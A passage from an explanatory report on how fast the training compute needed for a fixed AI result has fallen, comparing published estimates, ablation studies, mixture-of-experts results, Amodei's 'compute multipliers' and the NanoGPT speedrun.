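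After a breakthrough, a writer can also exaggerate the saving by comparing the new method with whichever earlier approach needed the most compute, even if nobody had planned to use it. This is partly true of the protein comparison, where the 20-million-fold saving is relative to a simulation that structure predictors had mostly given up on. Fame is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. AI Impacts found no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths when penicillin was introduced, and obscure earlier cotton gins may have brought larger improvements than Eli Whitney's.

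The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a goal looks hopeless, people may not bother to estimate the compute it needs. A method that then reaches the goal with little compute will fail the first part of the test, however much compute it saved.

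## How fast has the compute needed for a fixed AI result fallen?

Forecasters can estimate how fast AI training has become more efficient on average, even if they cannot predict the next new method. Published central estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 20-fold a year. They cover different tasks and periods, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in estimation methods.

### Two ways to measure the fall

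The simpler method is to pick a score, list the models that reach it, and keep each one that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots these models' compute over time on a logarithmic scale and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly rate of decline.

The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once, including those that set no record. In its simplest form,

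performance = constant + k × ln(compute) + g × year

Here k is the benefit of more compute and g is the benefit of a later release date. A year of progress helps as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/k), which is about 4.5 if g is 0.3 and k is 0.2.

This equation measures algorithmic progress only indirectly, using the date to stand in for everything that compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues liken this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left over after counting the inputs. An error in k therefore causes an error in the estimated rate of progress. If k were really 0.12, the same g would mean a 12-fold gain each year.

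### The early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown tracked the cheapest model. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. OpenAI lists the record holders:

| Model | Date | Total reduction in compute | Reduction since the last record | Months since the last record |
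|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 27 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.6 | 31 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 1.9 | 3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2 | 12 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.8 | 11 |

The compute needed halved every 16 months on average, a 1.7-fold fall each year. Six models are too few for a meaningful error range, and Hernandez and Brown gave none. They found faster falls in other tasks. In translation, a Transformer beat a 2014 model three years later with 61 times less compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI surpassed its own champion system three months later with 5 times less compute. That pace would give a 625-fold gain each year, which is a good reason to distrust yearly rates from short comparisons.

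This method also measures progress only after somebody has reached the target, so the 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. OpenAI points out that the breakthroughs behind a new capability may reduce the compute it needs from a "totally infeasible" amount to a large but feasible one.

The measured rate also depends on how hard the target is. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. Old methods can reach an easy score with only a little more compute than new ones, but they might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard score.

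Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to 124 image-recognition models, taking at most three from any paper. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a 2.5-fold reduction per year (range 1.4 to 8). Later models used compute more efficiently, but the data showed no clear evidence that they used training images more efficiently.

Ho and colleagues did the same for language models in 2024, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and newspapers. Their equation for the loss is

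L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b × t)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. Progress makes each parameter worth more at a rate of a/α a year, and each token at a rate of b/β. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up to the rate for compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes 2- to 6-fold from this study. The interval is narrow partly because it was calculated as if the equation were right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the central estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or 1.6-fold to 256-fold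 a year.

The central rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues caution that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold, because probably nobody in 2014 had trained a language model large enough for such a comparison.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers were measuring progress on benchmarks instead of loss, and they mostly found faster rates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and four co-authors published in December 2025, combines results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. To find k, the benefit of compute, Ho's team compared models of different sizes that the same developer had built with the same recipe. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each.

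Averaging the three model families gave k = 0.168. Frontier capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on the family. LLaMA 2 gave a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20, and the intervals for the separate families run from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different.

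Other choices changed the result just as much. Estimating k from all the models, regardless of recipe, gave 2.7-fold a year, and fitting compute and date together gave 20-fold. Tracking the model that reached each of ten capability levels with the least training compute gave 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold. This method can be badly wrong when two models are released close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

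Aaron Scher's estimate from the same month, listed by Epoch AI, also compared the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, though one level gave 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements raise the capabilities that leading developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the original model and the later models that match it with less compute both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with them. Catch-up progress can also be faster because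 followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leaders' outputs.

Forecasts based on a compute anchor need the frontier rate, because the anchor describes something nobody has built yet. The catch-up rate matters more for predicting how soon smaller developers could copy a dangerous model. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold in *The Closing Window* draws on Scher and on Ho and colleagues, so its two ends do not measure quite the same thing.

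In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter, called it "pretty shoddy", and gave a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner. Ho still thought a rate of several-fold a year was likely because different methods supported it. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on a test of academic knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

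The opening example needed a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If spending and hardware grow as before, effective compute reaches that increase in year 5 with a 2-fold yearly gain from algorithms, in year 3 with a 10-fold gain, and in year 2 with a 50-fold gain.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), published the same month, used a much larger dataset of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU. Its equation includes a separate term for each major developer to distinguish shared progress from one company's advantage. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5-fold.

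The results are very different if we track only the model that needed the least compute in the same data. The minimum compute needed for a score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. A minimum is always an extreme case, and efficiency varies widely between models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others, and even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile for efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. As more models come out, the luckiest or most specialised of them will set lower records even if typical methods don't improve.

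| What the estimate covers | Models | Method | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 6 | Cheapest model | 1.7-fold | None |
| Image recognition from 2012 | 124 | Equation | 2.5-fold | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 231 | Equation | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Combined capability score | 12 to find k | Equation | 6-fold | 1–50 (across families) |
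| Scher's catch-up rate | 2 to 8 per level | Cheapest model | 16-fold | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
| MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 809 | Equation | About 3.5-fold | None |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | – | Judgement | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

### Bias from differences between developers

The 2024 language-model equation treats all developers in a given year as equally good at algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low.

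If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, their models do well for both reasons. But the equation includes only data and date, so their whole advantage is counted as a benefit of data, and that benefit is overestimated. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by the benefit of data (b/β in the equation above), so the estimate is too low.

It is also plausible that better algorithms tend to go with less data, since a company whose algorithms are good enough to win with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a huge one. The benefit of data would then look too small, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers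 differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill roughly estimated the actual bias by comparing two values of β. Experiments that kept the algorithm fixed and varied the data gave about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the 2024 study overstated the growth rate of progress about ninefold (not the yearly multiplier). Compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, a gain of about 12% a year. The opening example would then reach its anchor in year 7, the same year as with no algorithmic progress.

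That correction is probably too large. The experiments subtracted a floor from the loss before fitting the exponent, but Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor. Leaving out the floor shrinks β and b by about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 therefore barely affects the halving time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument".

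Later studies address part of the problem. Comparing models within one LLaMA family keeps the algorithm nearly fixed, but relies on only 12 models. Mertens and colleagues' equation includes developer terms that remove lasting differences between companies, and the estimated rate of progress is still several-fold a year. But this estimate is sensitive to which models are included. With only the 122 models from the ten major developers, shared progress over the whole period falls from 7.5-fold to about 2.2-fold, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Developer terms also don't correct for a company choosing to train its most efficient designs with more or less compute than its others. Whitfill's preferred solution is an experiment that randomly assigns compute or algorithms.

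### Benchmark training and missing compute

If developers train a model specifically for the benchmarks used to judge it, its scores rise faster than its general ability, and researchers who rely on those scores overestimate progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks for this by splitting recent benchmarks into those that leading developers had publicised and those they had not, then calculating each model's capability from each set. Capability scores from the publicised set were 0.12 units higher on average, a difference that could easily have been chance.

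At k = 0.168, even a gap of 0.12 units corresponds to a twofold difference in compute. If the gap had built up over two years, removing it would lower the 6-fold estimate to about 4-fold.

Progress on mathematics looks unusual. Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold shared gain on a mathematics test, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and suggest that some developers targeted the mathematics test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores models typically reach at each level of pretraining compute, then checked whether later models beat them. These limits held almost exactly on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. A few exceptionally efficient new models could have passed the old limits without affecting this result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a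 general gain of 10-fold a year at the same pretraining compute.

The 2024 language-model study left out post-training, so it missed any gains post-training brought. Newer studies use benchmark scores, which reflect post-training, but developers rarely publish how much compute it took. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and the same amount for post-training, an analyst who sees only the pretraining figure will overestimate the model's efficiency by a factor of two. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. They also use more compute for every answer, which training compute does not include.

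The estimates for language models also count better training data as algorithmic progress.

### The falling price of running models

The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, though this may not measure the same trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year.

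Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so no seller can charge much above cost. Prices for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves a fall of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This holds only for the best-value models, since the adjusted price on the same test showed no clear fall across all open-weight models.

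*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this 3.2-fold rate with the older training estimates, which work out to 2.7-fold for language and 2.5-fold for vision. The rates are close, but they measure different things. Training compute is used once, while the price of running a model depends on its size and on how many tokens it produces per answer.

Developers can spend more compute on training a model so that it takes less compute to run. Training a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose a model half that size can match it after training on 4 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes twice as much compute to train and half as much to run. The price of using the model would fall even though the training compute for that result had doubled.

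Although a fixed score became cheaper to achieve, running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### What a smooth trend can hide

These yearly rates are all averages. The 2024 language-model equation assumes steady progress, so it gives a smooth exponential whether the real improvements arrived steadily or in two or three jumps.

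Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the pace of progress by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Of the five years they tried, only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. They add that their data could not rule out smaller changes, and that their method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods or the effect of a single innovation.

Progress looks uneven when the data isn't fitted to a steady rate. The record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet didn't change for 31 months, then fell twice in three months. Mertens and colleagues estimated each of their three periods separately. Relative to the first period, shared efficiency was about 7.8 times higher in the second and 7.5 times higher in the third. These point estimates suggest that all the progress came early and then stopped, although the margins of error are wide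 enough to allow some later gain. An average of 3.5-fold a year doesn't match the rate of progress in either part of that record.

As with the factoring record, the smooth curve is not evidence against large individual steps. Gundlach and colleagues attribute close to 90% of the gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a log scale, to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. As training runs grow, the increasing benefit from these innovations can look like a steady series of new discoveries.

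## Do AI gains come from many small improvements or a few large ones?

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with old and new components and compared them to trace the gains to particular inventions. They concluded that most of the progress up to 2023 came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, instead describes a constant flow of improvements, most of them small. Gundlach's team and Amodei are describing different years and counting different things, so both can be partly right.

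### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer. In each, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
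| Plain gradient descent to AdamW | Decides how to adjust each parameter during training | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Layernorm to RMSNorm | Simplifies the normalising step | 1.09 |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | Changes the size of adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

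None of these changes gives a twofold gain. The measured gains also depend on the setup. For example, plain gradient descent came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW only when each adjustment used a batch of 64 text samples, and it did very badly with batches larger than 128. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers proposing an improvement usually reported a much larger gain than later comparisons found.

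The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule together. The separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. With the step from LSTM to Transformer included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. An old component works badly among new ones, so reverting it alone overstates the gain from its replacement.

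The size of this effect is uncertain. The factor of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many runs. When the researchers compared individual training runs instead, the modern design was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one, much closer to the 3.55 expected from multiplication.

### The switch from LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text to find out which gains grow with compute. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Extending the fitted lines to the training compute of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues had used published results to estimate the Transformer's gain at between 3-fold and 46-fold.

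The changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely affect the slope. The exponent is 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the two as equal, which is reasonable for runs this small. But if the difference is real, it would roughly double the modern design's advantage as compute grows by eight orders of magnitude.

A small FLOP-based test can also miss gains that appear only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. This technique helps large models much more than small ones, where it makes little difference. Normalisation, by contrast, sped up training at every size.

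### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other large change was not an invention. It corrected a mistaken rule about how many parameters a model should have for a given compute budget. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the Kaplan rule, the best number of parameters N and of training tokens D for a budget of C FLOP are

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Ten times the compute therefore buys a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, which increases both about equally, comes from this formula for loss:

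L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows, but the loss cannot fall below 1.69. At a budget of 10²³ FLOP, the two rules give very different models.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss by the Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 222 billion | 75 billion | 2.12 |
| Best split | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.00 |

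This difference in loss corresponds to the sevenfold gain at that scale. The two rules nearly agree around 10¹⁸ FLOP, which helps explain why the mistake lasted until 2022. Later researchers traced it to Kaplan and colleagues using small models, not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens, and keeping the warm-up period (when the learning rate rises from a low start) the same length for every run. Byrnes adds, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, that finding the mistake took a series of very expensive training runs, which nobody had much reason to pay for until models were large enough for the mistake to matter.

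### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combine their measurements with published estimates to reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. Earlier versions of this estimate were larger. Their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave 6,930-fold, and an extension to the compute of 2025 gave 21,400-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. The other 12% is a factor of about 2.7, roughly the product of the 1.33-fold gain from newer Transformer components and the twofold gain the researchers assume for mixture-of-experts models. If the newer components actually gave a 2.7-fold gain, as the individual runs suggest, the two large changes would still account for about 79%.

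The total is about a sixth of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and many untested small changes could make up the rest.

A developer training a small model would have seen little of this progress. At the scale of the experiments, all the known improvements together give less than a 100-fold gain.

### Progress depends on the starting point

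Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by 63% a year. Its efficiency relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, would not rise, because they assume a fixed twofold advantage.

If a forecast's compute anchor is the compute a capability would need with a Transformer, the anchor already includes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A forecaster who then applies a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs counts that advantage twice and predicts too early a date.

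### Testing the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models. Anson Ho reviewed the first version in Epoch AI's newsletter and found the argument persuasive overall, but he objected to the "heroic" extrapolation from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to conclusions about 10²³ FLOP.

In the latest version, Gundlach and colleagues test how much this matters by changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year. When they let that performance vary, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two large changes account for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more robust than the estimate of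 the total.

A badly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the gap. To guard against this, Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Switching it off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size. But most of the other settings came from a 2017 recipe for small LSTMs, in which the training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They accept that a thorough search at every size might narrow the gap.

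Earlier studies give mixed evidence on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found the same data exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 study that found little difference between several translation models, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid. Neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure Transformer. A 2021 study of speech models did, and it found a steeper slope for the Transformer.

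The best evidence that a recurrent network can scale as well as a Transformer comes from xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can be trained in parallel. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every compute budget. With 22 training tokens per parameter, its exponent was 0.047 and the Transformer's was 0.050. These fits have no floor, so their exponents can't be compared with Gundlach and colleagues'. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM, but they used the same training recipe for both designs, and their experiment was far larger than Gundlach and colleagues'.

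This suggests that attention isn't the only way to get a steep slope, though it doesn't show that the LSTM of 2017 would have kept up. Like the Transformer, xLSTM stacks many layers, alternating those that mix information between tokens with those that process each token separately. The move from LSTM to Transformer may therefore be several improvements that researchers happened to adopt together, and counting it as one large step is partly a matter of labelling.

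Beck and colleagues' comparison also includes a textbook change in how compute grows with input length. Attention needs compute proportional to the square of the passage's length, while xLSTM's equivalent needs compute proportional to the length itself. xLSTM's advantage therefore grows with the length of the passages a developer trains on.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the gain is larger and grows with compute. They trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and calculated how much compute a dense model would need to match each mixture-of-experts model. The gain was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts for each token. For any given share, it also rose with the compute budget.

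Researchers used experiments of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict that, at 10²² FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time would be more than seven times as compute-efficient as a dense model. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, but the mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores.

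This prediction came true, but the result confirms the size of the gain at only one scale, not that the gain grows with scale. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the dense model, which was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. A larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute.

By Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain for such a mixture-of-experts model rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster, roughly doubling over the same range. Theory also leaves it uncertain whether the mixture-of-experts gain grows with compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters, and concludes that adding experts can mainly change the constants.

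Replacing the constant twofold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' total with a sevenfold, scale-dependent one would raise the share of scale-dependent changes from 88% to about 97%. But the newer designs that Tian and colleagues tested mostly came after the period the total covers, so they are better evidence that large scale-dependent gains continued after 2023 than grounds for revising the total.

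### Amodei's multipliers and DeepSeek-V3

Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, describes progress as a series of "compute multipliers", each of which cuts the cost of a given result by some factor. He writes that every leading AI company regularly finds many of them, often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x) and occasionally very large (about 10x). He guesses that their combined effect is now about 4x a year.

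Even if most multipliers are small, a few large ones could provide most of the progress, because a single tenfold multiplier equals about 13 multipliers of 1.2 combined. Reaching 4-fold a year with multipliers of 1.2 alone would take seven or eight of them, which seems plausible for a company with hundreds of researchers, provided the gains multiply. Amodei does not say how often the large ones come. His account is valuable because he can see results that companies keep secret, but that secrecy also means outsiders cannot check it.

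His example was DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024 and which drew attention for its low training cost. Amodei called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", not a unique breakthrough. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he thought it came close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. If compute needs fall 4-fold a year, a model released 7 to 10 months later should need 2.2 to 3.2 times less compute, so a substantially cheaper model was to be expected. Amodei had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because it was a competitor and his essay argued for export controls.

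The design of DeepSeek-V3 fits the view that AI gains come from many modest improvements. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a compressed form of attention, a better way to balance work among experts, and training the model to predict several tokens at once. Gundlach replied that their paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that he considers several of the later techniques important.

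The changes in model design look too modest to explain the fastest estimates of progress. Anson Ho points out that a 10-fold efficiency gain each year over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would make the later model about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and gains that depend on scale explain much of the difference.

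### Hardware-specific gains and double counting

Byrnes doubts that Amodei's multipliers can compound for long. He estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have given perhaps a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He suspects that many of Amodei's multipliers come from fitting the software to particular chips, for example by using less precise numbers or dividing the work better between machines. These gains are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit.

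They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work and are busy 60% of the time, so it gets 60 units. It doubles the number of chips, but connecting them all causes delays, and they are now busy only 40% of the time. The company gets 80 units. Its engineers then fix the delays, which brings the chips back to 60% and the total to 120 units. The company now gets twice as much work as it did at the start, all of it explained by having twice as many chips. An analyst who also credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would get a threefold increase.

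Published figures on how busy chips are support this view. The same commenter lists 30% for a 2019 Nvidia system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and about 40% for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and 2025. The highest figure listed is 55%, for one system in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in those years, but most of it went into keeping larger clusters about as busy as the smaller ones had been.

Byrnes is less convincing on what Amodei counted. He first applied the 4-fold annual rate to all seven years since 2018, implying a 16,000-fold gain, but Amodei had offered that rate as a guess about the present. Byrnes now argues that Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold, but admits that he is still confused by the passage and has never trained a language model.

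As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6-fold of the drop, the learning algorithm for 5-fold, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5-fold and data for 8-fold. This split is a guess, though the total follows from the two training costs. If the hardware figure is right, software improvements of all kinds cut the cost about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Nanochat is too small to benefit much from changes whose gains grow with scale.

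### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public history of small improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can enter, and every record comes with its code. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Training became 31 times faster over that period, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. The average record therefore cut training time by only 4% or 5%, but together the records made training about 6.5 times faster each year.

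The average combines fast early progress with much slower progress later. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalls a 15-fold improvement in the first eight months or so, after which many people thought the contest had run out of ideas. The next 14 months brought only another twofold improvement. The post covers a later three-month stretch with 16 separate changes, which each saved between half a second and four seconds, or about 28 seconds in total. Together, the ten changes to the learning method saved twice as much time as the six that were pure engineering.

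These results seem to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found a gain of less than 10-fold from the components they tested at small scale. The results differ partly because the contest began from a baseline that lacked many known techniques. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas contestants imported from elsewhere, 3-fold to ideas they adapted, and only 1.6-fold to new ones. Contestants also optimise for one model size, one target and one set of chips, so some of their tricks would be useless in other settings.

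However, most of the speedup seems to have come from needing less arithmetic rather than from engineering for particular chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI coding tools to estimate how many FLOP each record holder needed, and found that FLOP fell about as fast as training time, though the estimates are rough. Byrnes's ceiling on chip use does not limit reductions in arithmetic.

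Recent improvements have been small even with a lot of effort. Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds in June, 3% below the previous one. A separate contest lets entrants change little except the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides each adjustment to the model. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of training steps needed by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

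### Do small gains survive at larger scale?

The optimizer Muon was one of the speedrun's early successes, and is a good test of whether gains from small models carry over to large ones. The commenter on Byrnes's post puts its gain over AdamW at about twofold, and earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times for new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested Muon and nine other optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one carefully. The best optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

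Poor tuning explains part of the difference from the earlier claims. Settings that suit a new optimizer may not suit AdamW, so using the same settings for both can make the new optimizer look better than it is. Comparing models partway through training can also mislead, because the ranking can change by the end.

It is unclear whether the decline continues beyond 1.2 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found almost the same exponent for Muon and AdamW, which would make Muon's advantage roughly constant. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon, so they evidently thought Muon worthwhile at that size. But the speedrun model has 124 million parameters, close to the size at which Wen and colleagues found the largest gain. Multiplying the speedrun's gains together and applying the product to a leading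 model would therefore probably overestimate the benefit.

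## How much of the measured gain comes from better data?

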